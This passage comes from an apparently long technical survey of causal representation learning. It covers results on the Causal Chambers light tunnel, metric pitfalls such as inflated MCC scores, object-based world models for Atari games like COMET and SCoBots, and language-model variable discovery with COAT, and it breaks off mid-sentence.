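The apparatus is a light tunnel, one of the Causal Chambers, a set of physical test rigs with known causes and effects. Light from red, green and blue LEDs passes through two rotating polarisers (filters that let through light vibrating in one direction) to a camera. Sensors along the way measure the light, the electric current and the polariser angles. According to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), the full rig records 41 variables, and an experimenter can set 32 of them. The test uses five: the brightness of each colour and the angle of each polariser.

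The colours should be easy to recover. A pixel's intensity rises roughly in proportion to the brightness of the LEDs, except in the overexposed centre of the image. The polarisers multiply the light's intensity by cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles.

The two angles are harder to recover than this simple formula suggests, because the dimming depends only on the difference between them. Polarisers at 10° and 40° let through 75% as much light as aligned ones, and so do polarisers at 30° and 60°. A program therefore has to find each angle from fainter traces, perhaps reflections off the rotating frames.

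The images do contain those traces. Gamella and colleagues trained a small neural network on 5,000 images labelled with the true settings. On 500 new images, it predicted the settings with an R² of 0.976 for the data used with the first two methods and 0.914 for the data used with the third. Because this network learned from labels, its scores are not a fair target for methods that have to work without labels.

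Real photographs also contain noise. The LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second, the camera adds errors, and the polarisers change the strength of both effects. To find out how much the noise matters, the researchers built a simulator that always produces the same image from the same settings. They then ran each method on both real and simulated images.

A computer program chose the settings, including how they depended on one another, so the causal graph among them is artificial. The test can therefore show whether a method handles the way real causes turn into images, but not whether causes in nature follow the rules that the method assumes, such as linear equations.

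### Contrastive learning with one intervention per setting

The first method learns by contrasting ordinary images with images from interventions. The researchers gave it 60,000 images in six batches. One batch came from the undisturbed system, and for each of the others they had shifted the average value of one setting. They also gave the method each image's batch label and the number of variables, but not the values of the settings.

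The researchers scored the learned variables with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). This score pairs each learned variable with a different true one, chooses the pairing with the highest correlations, and averages them without regard to sign. The table shows the results over five training runs:

| | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| MCC (ideally 1) | 0.285 ± 0.054 | 0.891 ± 0.005 |
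| Graph errors (ideally 0) | 7.6 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 0.0 |

The researchers kept exactly as many arrows as the true graph has, so every missing arrow comes with a false one. A reversed arrow also counts as two graph errors here, so each wrong arrow adds two errors. On real images, the average and spread imply that four runs got four arrows wrong and the fifth got three wrong. The original method also chooses the number of arrows this way, but doing so again requires knowing the true graph.

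The large difference between the two columns seems to come from the assumption in the method's implementation that the same settings always produce the same image, which is true of the simulator but not of the tunnel. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method has the delicate statistical task of detecting the effects of interventions, and that noise may hide these effects.

The simulator also smooths out fine details, such as reflections from the polariser frames, so noise is not the only difference between the simulated and real images. Adding noise to the simulated images step by step would better isolate its effect.

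Changing the training settings did not help. Across 54 combinations, the average score on the variables ranged only from 0.18 to 0.36. In early trials, the method also failed unless the random part of each setting averaged zero, a condition that a user could easily overlook.

A user could have noticed this failure without knowing the true settings, because the five runs on real images produced very different graphs, while the runs on simulated images had nearly identical scores. Comparing several runs is an easy check, although runs that agree can still all be wrong.

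### Comparing several views

The second method compares different measurements of the same situation, called views, and looks for what they have in common. The light tunnel provides four views:

- the camera image, which depends on all five settings
- the current and the light readings from the first two sensor positions, which depend only on the colours
- the measured angle of the first polariser
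- the measured angle of the second polariser

Comparing the image with the first angle sensor, for example, should isolate the first polariser's angle, because no other setting directly affects both views. The researchers specified which part of the program's learned description should hold the shared information. The theory guarantees only that red, green and blue end up together in one group, apart from everything else, so even a perfect result would not separate the three colours from one another.

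The program recovered the colours fairly well. In one set of runs from the search over training settings, the learned numbers for the image and the light sensors predicted red, green and blue with R² values of 0.81, 0.71 and 0.88, respectively. But they also predicted the second polariser's angle, which the program should have discarded, with an R² of 0.64. Some of this overlap is harmless, because the settings depended on one another, as the positions of the taxi and its passenger did in Taxi.

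The program recovered the polariser angles poorly. In the same set of runs, comparing the image with an angle sensor recovered that sensor's angle with an R² of only 0.38, even though the sensor's reading was one of the inputs and is almost a linear function of the true angle.

The networks were capable of the task. When trained with labels, they recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993 from images and 0.998 from the angle sensors. Noise was not the main problem either, since the method did no better on simulated data. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the image network never learned to detect the faint traces of the polarisers.

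### CITRIS

The third method, CITRIS, is the predecessor of BISCUIT that requires the target of each intervention, meaning the variable it affects. It learns from sequences of images and receives the most supervision of the three methods. At every time step, the researchers supplied the target or indicated that there had been no intervention.

The dataset has 100,000 steps, 80,000 of them for training. Red and the first polariser wandered at random. Green moved towards red's previous value, and blue towards green's. The second polariser turned towards the first if there was more blue than red and away from it otherwise. In 70% of the steps, the program also set one of the five inputs to a random value.

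CITRIS can use several learned numbers for one variable, so it sorts its 16 numbers into groups, one per setting, with a spare group for the rest. The researchers then tested how well each group predicted each setting. The table gives diagonal and off-diagonal scores, as for the grid worlds:

| | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Own setting, average R² (ideally 1) | 0.092 ± 0.056 | 0.120 ± 0.068 |
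| Another setting, highest R² (ideally 0) | 0.620 ± 0.091 | 0.636 ± 0.107 |

The groups contained very little information about the settings they were supposed to represent, and in a typical run at least one group contained much more about a different setting. A label based on these groups would therefore have been wrong, even though the researchers had supplied the target of every intervention.

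Noise cannot explain this result, because the theory behind CITRIS allows for noise and the method also failed on simulated images. Gamella and colleagues tried a simpler model of how the variables change, a different number of learned variables, fixed groups and twice as much training, but none of these changes helped. They also left out the original work's step for choosing the best version of the model, because that step uses the true values. Scores recorded during training showed no sign that leaving it out had made the result worse.

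### Wrong assumptions and failed training

The simulated images help separate two kinds of failure. The contrastive method worked fairly well once the noise and fine detail were gone, so the main obstacle was probably its assumption about how settings produce images. A new theory that allows for such noise might help. The multiview method and CITRIS failed on the simulated images too. Their identifiability proofs don't guarantee that a neural network will find the right solution, and these failures suggest that training did not reach it.

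The second diagnosis is less certain, because a method can fail on simulated images for reasons other than training. One possible reason is a mismatch between the angle scale and the light. A polariser lets through almost the same light at −89° as at 89°, but these angles are at opposite ends of the scale in the CITRIS data. This mismatch may also help explain why the network with labels did worse on those data. The researchers propose a simpler test with only the three colours to avoid this problem.

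Gamella and colleagues blame the poor results on the fragility of the methods, including their sensitivity to network design, training procedure and numerical settings. Their own searches only partly support this explanation, since performance was not particularly sensitive to the numerical settings they varied. Network design and training procedure remain plausible causes.

A mistake in the researchers' own code is a less likely explanation, because they used the original code where they could, got help from the methods' developers, and first ran each method on artificial data like that in the original work. But they tested only one method from each of three families, and favoured methods with available code. They did not test BISCUIT or Action-Controllable Factorization, so the result gives reason to doubt that those methods would work on a real camera but does not prove that they would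 fail.

### The same apparatus with the variables given

Programs do much better on the light tunnel when people supply the variables. In *CDFM*, Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave their pretrained network a table of the tunnel's settings and sensor readings, so it only had to infer the causal arrows between them.

CDFM learned from simulated data, as CauScale did, but its training covered a wider range of situations. The graphs had up to 100 variables. The relationships included linear, curved and discrete ones, some values were missing, and 15% of the training batches had hidden common causes. The network works as follows:

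1. It summarises the distribution of each column, including which values are missing.
2. It compares the samples with one another and the variables with one another, in alternating steps.
3. It fills in missing values, relying mainly on the variables that its current graph lists as likely causes. Good guesses are a sign that the graph is right.
4. It gives each possible arrow a probability. A rule learned from other simulated graphs then decides how high the probability must be to keep the arrow.

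The last step matters because several programs described earlier needed the true graph to choose their threshold, and CDFM does not.

*Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) describes the true graph for this kind of light-tunnel data as having 20 variables and 39 arrows. Together with the published percentages, this gives the following counts, in which a reversed arrow counts as false:

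| Program | Approach | Real arrows found | False arrows | Structural Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDFM | Pretrained network | 24 | 3 | 17 |
| TabCausal | Pretrained network | 19 | 5 | 25 |
| GES | Score search | 13 | 9 | 35 |
| PC | Independence tests | 9 | 16 | 43 |
| DirectLiNGAM | Linear equations | 25 | 37 | 44 |
| AVICI | Pretrained network | 0 | 2 | 41 |

CDFM's graph was mostly right but was missing 15 real arrows. The bottom three programs did worse than an empty graph, which would score 39.

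Performance on simulated data did not predict these results well. AVICI ranked real arrows above false ones about 76% of the time in Qiao and colleagues' simulations, but only 42% of the time on the light tunnel, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

Experimental data helped CDFM little. The second task used data from 20 conditions, many of them interventions. The network cannot take as input which variable was changed, so Qiao and colleagues had to analyse each condition separately and average the results. CDFM found the same number of real arrows as in the first task.

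CDFM also had trouble when it had less information. Given 95 real pairs of variables from various sciences, it chose the right causal direction for 67%, which was the best result among the programs compared but not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Other results on the tunnel depend on which variables and data are used. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) used ten variables (the three colours, the current and six light readings) and left out the polariser angles. The researchers had programmed green to depend on red and blue to depend on green, and in separate batches they broke these links by setting one colour independently. Their program had no information about which colour they had set, but it recovered all 23 real links and added four false ones.

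*CausalArena* (2026) compared many discovery programs on a larger version of the task, and the results were worse. A version of score search that uses interventions found 72% of the real arrows, but more than half of the arrows it drew were false. Its structural Hamming distance was 71, worse than the 57 of two programs that found no real arrows.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of Gamella and colleagues, because the discovery programs looked for arrows between known settings and sensor readings, while the earlier methods had to find the settings in photographs. The scores still show that a program can learn how the tunnel's parts affect one another despite the noise, once it is told what the parts are.

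No later method seems to have passed the original image test. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset, but to predict how a light sensor responds to the red LEDs when green and blue are known. The program receives the LED settings as numbers, so it does not have to find them in an image.

### Realistic simulated scenes

Results from one real apparatus may reflect its peculiarities, but a much broader test supports the same conclusion. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used graphics software to create 24 kinds of scene, including people in rooms, colliding objects, robots handling things and city traffic. Depending on the scene, between 3 and more than 100 variables determine what the viewer sees.

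They compared four causal methods with a network trained on the true values. The table shows averages over three scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it passes through a material. Here R² measures how well all the learned numbers together predict the true variables:

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the true values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
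| Sufficient change (compares several domains) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity (prefers few links) | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods have a high R² and a low MCC, which means they kept most of the information about the scene but spread each true variable over several learned ones. That may be good enough for another program, which can recombine the learned variables, but it is little use to a person who wants to read how far the spring is compressed from a single number.

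The comparison was harsh in some ways. The contrastive and multiview methods are guaranteed to recover only groups of variables, so a low MCC does not contradict their theory. Chen and colleagues also deliberately used data that violated the methods' assumptions. For example, the sufficient-change method needs at least 2n + 1 domains if n variables change between them, so three such variables would require seven domains, but the images had only four. When the researchers generated a new spring scene with enough domains, the method's MCC clearly improved.

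A real user often couldn't check such conditions, and wrong information can be worse than too little. In another experiment, the researchers gave the sufficient-change method incorrect labels for the rooms people were standing in. Its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. An agent's log could contain similar errors, such as the wrong room or action.

Videos were harder still. Chen and colleagues used two scenes, one with falling objects and one with a robot, to test five methods designed for sequences. The highest MCC was 0.25 in both scenes. Neither scene has realistic sensor noise, so noise cannot be the only obstacle to using such methods on robots.

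Li and colleagues later tried several ways of training on CausalVerse. Contrastive training reached an MCC of 0.36 in one setting and 0.62 in another, again with a much higher R² (0.92 and 0.94).

### How the wrong variables can score 0.98

A high MCC would not have been conclusive either. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the standard scores can be high for bad descriptions and low for good ones. They built descriptions with known faults and checked whether the scores detected them. They did this without training any networks, to rule out problems with training.

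Correlated variables cause one of the problems. Suppose two settings, red and green, both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a program learns these two numbers:

- first number = 3 × red + 2 × green
- second number = 2 × red + 3 × green

Neither number represents a single colour. If red and green are independent, the first number's correlation with red is 3/√13 = 0.83. The second number's correlation with green is the same, so the MCC is 0.83.

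If red and green usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, the first number's covariance with red becomes 3 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.8, and its variance becomes 9 + 4 + 12 × 0.9 = 23.8. Its correlation with red is therefore 4.8/√23.8 = 0.98. The MCC rises to 0.98 although the program computes the same mixtures as before. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 for such mixtures as the correlation between the true variables approaches 1.

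The fault would matter once the colours stopped moving together. An overseer might label the first number "red" and use the ordinary data to convert it to a brightness. If somebody then raised green by two standard deviations and left red alone, the overseer's display would show red rising by about 0.8 standard deviations. Many variables in an agent's records usually move together, such as the positions of a robot's hand and the cup it is carrying, and an overseer most needs a correct reading when something unusual separates them.

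MCC can also be high when variables are missing, because it is calculated only from matched pairs. A description of the door world could leave out the door and still get a perfect score. In one test with ten true variables, Joshi and colleagues kept one and discarded the other nine, and the MCC was still 1.

Too few samples also inflate the MCC, because when there are many learned numbers, some will match a true variable by luck. Random noise reached an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many learned numbers as samples. This problem hardly affects the light tunnel, where the contrastive method learned only five numbers and the test set had 6,000 images.

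R² avoids most of these errors, but it cannot distinguish separate variables from mixed ones if it is calculated from all the learned numbers together. In the example with red and green, it would be 1 whatever the correlation, because the two learned numbers together determine both colours. A third common score, DCI, checks whether each learned number helps to predict only one true variable. It falls when the variables are mixed, but it can rise again misleadingly if the program learns many more numbers than there are true variables. For one kind of mixture, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the program learned more numbers. Joshi and colleagues found no score that was reliable in all their tests, and they recommend always reporting what random noise would score on the same data.

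Experimenters who control the true variables can also avoid correlation by varying them independently in the final test. Gamella and colleagues did this for CITRIS, using 1,000 images with independently drawn settings. They scored the contrastive method on dependent settings, so its MCC of 0.891 on simulated images may be too high. Even with independent variables, that score would not mean the method had separated them cleanly, because two learned numbers equal to 2 × red + green and red + 2 × green would have an MCC of 0.894.

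## Atari games described by objects and equations

Programs had trouble finding the variables in Gamella and colleagues' photographs, but in video games a detector can pick out the objects on the screen, and properties such as their positions can serve as the state variables. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a program called COMET, which learns an equation for how each property changes. COMET also reads the game's memory, which makes its task much easier than a robot's.

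### From a frame of Pong to an equation

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The game runs on an emulator of the Atari 2600, an old console with only 128 bytes of memory.

COMET relies on symbolic regression. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula that somebody has chosen, while symbolic regression also searches for the formula and prefers short ones. The steps are as follows, with invented numbers for the ball:

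1. A person plays one game of about 8,000 steps while the program records the frames, the actions and the contents of memory.
2. The detector lists the objects in each frame. In one frame, the ball's vertical position is 100.
3. Symbolic regression looks for a memory value that explains this position. It finds Ball.y = sᵢ − 14, so sᵢ is 114 in this frame.
4. The program then looks for a rule that updates sᵢ and finds sᵢ ← sᵢ + sⱼ. If sⱼ is 2, sᵢ becomes 116 and the ball appears at 102 in the next frame.
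5. The value sⱼ is new, so the program looks for its rule too, including the condition under which it changes. It continues until every value in the rules has a rule of its own.
6. The language model GPT-4o reads the equations and names the values. It correctly identified sⱼ as the ball's vertical velocity.

As in a structural causal model, the equations determine the arrows, and anything in an update condition also counts as a cause. Here, the ball's next position has arrows from its present position and its velocity. The equation also gives the size and direction of each effect, which the arrows do not show.

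However, a formula that fits one recorded game may stop working when somebody changes a variable from outside.

### Two wrong equations

Dillies and colleagues tested COMET on Pong and on Freeway, in which a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic. The memory locations COMET found for visible properties matched a list that other researchers had published. Dillies and colleagues checked the remaining values by changing them in memory. For example, setting the ball's horizontal speed to 0 should make the ball move straight up or down.

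In Freeway, COMET found counters that make some cars move only every third or fourth frame. No single frame shows these counters.

Two of COMET's equations were wrong. In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. COMET's equation instead gives the paddle the same vertical velocity as the ball. This rule is simpler and nearly always fits, because the paddle stays close to the ball. But when the ball is above the paddle and falling, the real paddle moves up, while COMET's equation predicts that it moves down.

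In Freeway, the equations for the cars included a memory value that is always −1 during play, apparently in place of the constant −1. The equations' predictions were right, but changing that value in memory did not affect the cars' speed, so the causal arrow from the value to the speed was false.

Dillies and colleagues suggest letting the program change memory values itself, which would expose both errors. They also suggest asking a language model to choose the more sensible rule. The first remedy is safer, because a language model could also find "the paddle moves at the ball's speed" sensible.

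They do not report what share of the equations was correct or how well the models predicted new games. Despite the paper's title, they also did not train an agent on the models, so any effect on decisions is unknown.

### The detector and the game's memory

The object detector contains much of the knowledge that COMET needs. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) wrote the detection rules for each game by hand, in two versions. One version filters the picture by colour. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the scores, so a further rule specifies where on the screen each can appear. The other version calculates the objects' positions from the game's memory, using formulas that people worked out by comparing memory with the screen and by changing one byte at a time.

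Dillies and colleagues do not say which version they used. If they used the second, the equation Ball.y = sᵢ − 14 may only recover a formula that people had already written into the detector.

People also chose the properties, which are each object's type, position, width, height and colour, plus an orientation or a value such as the score where needed. The permitted mathematical operations also matter, although Dillies and colleagues do not list them. For example, a rule like "move up if the ball is above" would be hard to express briefly using only addition and multiplication.

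Dillies and colleagues acknowledge that most rival methods have no access to memory. They argue that most agents train at least partly in simulators, and that an exact model could serve as the target for other methods.

Even full access to a game's memory may not reveal every object. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, point out that the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo, a climbing game, are not stored there. They rewrote more than 45 Atari games by hand, in versions whose objects and rules researchers can inspect directly. Researchers could also use these versions to grade programs like COMET.

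### A Pong agent that relied on the wrong paddle

A readable state can reveal a fault even without equations. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, which choose each action in stages that a person can inspect:

1. OCAtari lists the objects and their properties.
2. Functions that people have chosen calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
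3. A small neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions from these numbers.
4. A decision tree learns to copy the network and then replaces it.

The tree itself chooses each move, so its branches show exactly which values led to that move. A surrogate model fitted to another agent could not guarantee this.

In Pong, the branches for one game position compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The researchers found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

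To check this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary agents that learn from pixels fell to the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the image mattered to the pixel agents, the usual explanation tool, had not revealed this problem. They had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a good player.

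Hiding a paddle also produces an unfamiliar picture, which could by itself confuse a pixel agent. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but still while the ball approaches the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that holds the opponent still by overwriting its vertical position in memory with the previous value. Scores dropped in this test as well.

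To correct this, the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. The new agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. In ordinary Pong it won by 17.5 points on average, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots without such guidance. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

The same method exposed a different problem in Kangaroo, where the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo. The tree showed that the agent was punching monkeys on the bottom floor, which earns more points. Removing a variable would not have helped, because the agent was doing what the score rewarded. The researchers instead added a reward for progress towards the baby, and the retrained agent completed the level every time.

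### Would a causal graph have helped?

The researchers discovered and corrected the Pong agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle without using a causal graph. They needed named variables, a policy they could read and a modified game to test their suspicion. They also knew how people are supposed to play Pong, so they recognised that the paddle was a stand-in for the ball.

Even a correct graph of the game would not have given a program a reason to delete the opponent. The agent's paddle affects the ball, and the ball affects the opponent, so Wang and colleagues' sorting would class the opponent as controllable and keep it in the state. The opponent also affects the score, because a point depends on whether it reaches the ball. Without the opponent in its state, the corrected agent cannot aim away from the opponent, though Delfosse and colleagues note that the agent can still win with steep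 shots that are hard to catch.

A graph could have helped in a more limited way, by showing that the ball's flight does not depend on the opponent's paddle until the two touch. An overseer might then have asked why the agent uses the paddle to locate the ball. However, COMET got the relation between these two objects wrong.

Describing the world as objects does not prevent shortcuts either. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of 15 games, most of them easier than the originals. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 games. Colour changes hardly affected object-based agents, but most gameplay changes lowered their scores considerably. The SCoBots' decision trees were the most robust, losing less than 30% in nine games. The JAXtari researchers ran similar tests with a wider range of changes, and agents again did worse on most of them.

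### Game rules written as programs

Later researchers have replaced single equations with computer code. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of short Python rules about objects, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Each rule gives probabilities for what happens next, and the program combines them:

p(next) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next)^θᵢ

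Here pᵢ is the prediction of rule i, and θᵢ is a weight learned from the data.

The weights make the rules harder to interpret. Suppose one rule gives a 90% chance that the player moves left and a 10% chance that the player stays put. A second rule, about walls, gives the same outcomes 20% and 80%. With equal weights, the combined chance of moving is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) = 69%. If the second rule has twice the weight, the chance falls to 0.036/(0.036 + 0.064) = 36%. A person who reads both rules without their weights cannot tell which outcome has the higher probability under the model.

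Unlike Dillies and colleagues, Piriyakulkij and colleagues measured the effect on play. They gave the program a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and let a planner choose actions by simulating what would happen next. In Montezuma's Revenge, a hard game of ladders, ropes and skulls, the player earns the first points by reaching a key. The altered games had the same objects in new numbers or arrangements.

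| Player | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One short program (WorldCoder) | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many weighted rules (PoE-World) | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary learning agent, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The rules helped most where rewards are rare. PoE-World still lost heavily at Pong, although it had far less experience than the agent in the last row. In a separate count, its planner reached the key in five of nine attempts.

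For Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted 76% of the moving objects' properties correctly in frames from random play, but got the whole next frame right only 31% of the time. WorldCoder scored 58% and 10%. PoE-World's model of this game has more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's has fewer than 100. Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe such programs as interpretable but did not test whether readers could understand them. They also had to fix OCAtari's unreliable object detection by hand for each game.

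*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single program that contains all the rules and can draw the predicted scene. A language model writes the program from selected game records and a file that describes the objects, actions and fixed layout. Removing this file reduced the share of correct one-step predictions in Montezuma's Revenge from 46% to 24% for the main language model.

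In one test on this game, Mind-Studio predicted the player's exact position eight frames after the chosen action 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World's rules. However, the planner reached five of eight goals with either model, and also when it could look ahead in the real game, so the planner was probably the bottleneck.

Other researchers rely less on hand-written detectors. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) rebuilds SCoBots with parts trained without labels. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a program that groups image features into objects and learns a graph of which objects interact at each step.

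A network may also track objects without having them built in. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) used linear formulas to recover object positions and scores from the internal values of two image-based models of Pong and Breakout. Shifting those values changed the models' predictions accordingly. With this method, a person must still decide which quantities to look for.

### Mazes, water, crowds and hidden timers

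OCAtari counts something as an object only if it is small relative to the agent and the agent can interact with it. The maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man are therefore background, even though a player must know where they are to find a route. This is why Delfosse and colleagues list mazes and platforms as a limitation of SCoBots.

Liquids would be harder still, because poured water has no fixed number of parts to list, and a person would rather read its volume or level. In a crowd, the objects are clear but there are too many of them. A hundred people have 4,950 pairwise distances, while someone overseeing a robot in a railway station may only need to know the crowd's density and direction. SCoBots had a mild version of this problem in Freeway, where the researchers restricted the guided agent to the four closest objects.

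*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) describes places instead of objects, using variables such as "there is lava in this cell", which suit walls and spreading substances. Its program is almost the reverse of COMET, in that people supply the complete rules of the world and the program learns to recognise the contents of each cell from images. The only training labels describe whole episodes, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. The program recognised the contents much more accurately than two rival programs, but only in small grid worlds. The number of variables also grows quickly. A 10 by 10 grid with the six kinds of content in the paper's larger environment would need 600.

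Hidden quantities cause problems for both kinds of description. Dong and colleagues note that two game states can look identical but differ in ways that affect what happens next. Their program also cannot represent chance, so an action that looks safe in its preview may fail when an enemy moves at random. COMET could find Freeway's hidden counters because it had access to the game's memory. A robot watching real traffic would have to infer the timing of the lights from earlier observations.

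## Language models that propose variables and use causal graphs

In the Atari programs, people wrote the rules for detecting objects, and COMET used a language model only to name values it had already found. A language model could also be used in the earlier step of choosing which variables to measure. It has learned from large amounts of text which features of a situation people mention, so its variables would have ordinary names from the start. But it may describe how such situations usually work, even when the one at hand works differently.

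### Variables defined in words

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, present COAT, a program that turns raw text into a table of named variables and then into a causal graph. It needs one variable that somebody has already measured, such as the rating in a review of an apple. It then repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads some reviews, grouped by rating, and proposes variables that might explain the differences. Each comes with a rule for assigning values. For example, taste is 1 if the reviewer likes the apple's sweetness, −1 if the reviewer is disappointed by it, and 0 if the review doesn't mention it.
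2. A second language model applies these rules to every review and fills in the table.
3. A causal discovery algorithm, normally FCI, tests which variables still carry information about the rating once the others are held fixed.
4. The program groups the reviews by the variables it has kept, finds the group whose ratings are hardest to predict, and shows examples from it to the first model.

Suppose the program has kept taste and size as variables. Among 40 reviews of large, sweet apples, 20 have high ratings and 20 have low ones, so the uncertainty is one bit. Among 40 reviews of small, sour apples, 38 have low ratings, so the uncertainty is 0.29 bits. The program therefore shows the model the reviews of large, sweet apples. If some of these reviews complain about the smell, the model may propose aroma as a variable. If 18 of the 20 reviews of fragrant apples have high ratings and 18 of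 the other 20 have low ones, the uncertainty in this group falls to 0.47 bits.

The loop ends when a new round no longer changes the rating's Markov blanket, or when it reaches a fixed limit. The Markov blanket consists of the rating's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable helps to predict the rating.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the loop runs for long enough, it will probably capture nearly all the information the text contains about the rating. If each useful proposal captures half of the remaining information, five of them leave about 3%. However, the proof assumes that the model has some chance of proposing a useful variable as long as anything remains to explain. A model that lacks the relevant concept would break this assumption.

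The tests also need more data to detect weaker correlations. By the paper's formula for normally distributed variables, a program that has already kept four variables needs about 200 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting a fifth whose remaining correlation with the rating is 0.2, and nearly 800 if that correlation is 0.1.

This approach largely avoids the naming problem of programs like Action-Controllable Factorization, whose variables are unlabelled numbers. A reader who doubts a value for "taste" can check it by applying the written rule to the review.

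### Testing COAT on imaginary apples

The main test uses 200 reviews that GPT-4 wrote about imaginary apples. The researchers generated the apples' attributes from a known graph in which size, aroma and taste affect the rating, and the rating and nutritional value affect market potential. Juiciness is related to the rating but adds no information about it once the other five attributes are known.

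The table shows what share of the proposed variables were among those five:

| Language model | Task description only | One look at the reviews | One look, reasoning step by step | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 83% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 92% | 81% | 93% |
| LLaMA3-70b | 35% | 93% | 62% | 93% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 93% | 67% | 94% |

For three of these models, reading the reviews once did almost as well as the loop on this measure but missed more of the right variables. With GPT-4o, a single reading found three of the five. Step-by-step reasoning raised the number found to 4.7 on average, but GPT-4o then also included juiciness every time.

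COAT uses the discovery algorithm, rather than the language model, to draw the arrows. When asked directly which variable in each pair affects the other, GPT-4o found every real arrow, but only 45% of the arrows it drew were real, and the structural Hamming distance was 5.3. COAT with GPT-4o also found every real arrow, 79% of its arrows were real, and the distance was 1.0. COAT helped less with Qwen-1.5-110B, reducing the distance from 6.7 to 4.0 but finding fewer of the real arrows than direct questioning did.

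The apple test is easy in one important way, because GPT-4 wrote the reviews from a list of named attributes and the language models only had to recover words that another language model had put into the text. A robot's log might depend on something nobody has a word for.

Mistakes in filling in the table can also create false arrows. Liu and colleagues conclude that these mistakes are unrelated to the variables, which would make false arrows less likely. Their test supports that conclusion for GPT-4 (p = 0.9997) but not for GPT-3.5, whose mistakes seemed to depend on the attributes (p = 0.03).

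In a marketing test, being a new customer affected both whether people received a mailing and whether they visited a website. COAT did not propose "new customer" as a variable, but it proposed related ones such as shopping frequency and spending amount. These may be adequate substitutes for estimating the mailing's effect. But because their names are sensible, someone reading the graph couldn't tell that the original cause was a different variable.

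### From reviews to agents

COAT learns from existing records, while an agent can look for the evidence it needs. *WorldLLM* (2025) describes a similar loop for a text game in which an agent handles and combines objects. One language model predicts what will happen, using theories written in ordinary language, and another proposes better theories. A separate agent learns to seek out events that the current theories predict badly.

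Other successors also revise their causal models by interacting with an environment. CAMO, a program by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), runs "what if" tests inside a simulator to decide the direction of uncertain arrows in its causal graph. In *Causal-Aware Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues (2025) update a causal model with feedback from the environment and use it to guide a learning agent through 22 tasks in Crafter, an open-world game.

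### Turning learned variables into sentences

A language model can also work with variables that another program has learned from images. *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with BISCUIT, which learns variables based on which objects an agent's actions touch. The combined system represents actions as sentences, such as "you toggled the cyan traffic light".

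During planning, the language model suggests actions, and the learned causal model predicts the result of each one. The program turns the predicted state into a sentence such as "The blue car is at (2,3), the cyan traffic light is green". The language model then judges how promising that state is, and the search continues from there.

The variables did not acquire their names automatically. People still had to supply:

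- a small set of images labelled with the true value of every variable, such as each car's position
- rules for turning those values into sentences

The program uses the labelled images to find which learned numbers best predict each true variable, then trains a small predictor for that variable. For example, the first, third and seventh learned numbers might best predict the blue car's x-position. The sentences can describe only labelled variables, because the program has no names for the others. Gkountouras and colleagues list removing the need for these labels as future work.

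They tested the system in a small traffic grid and a simulated kitchen. The comparison program used the same language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3, both to choose actions and to predict their results:

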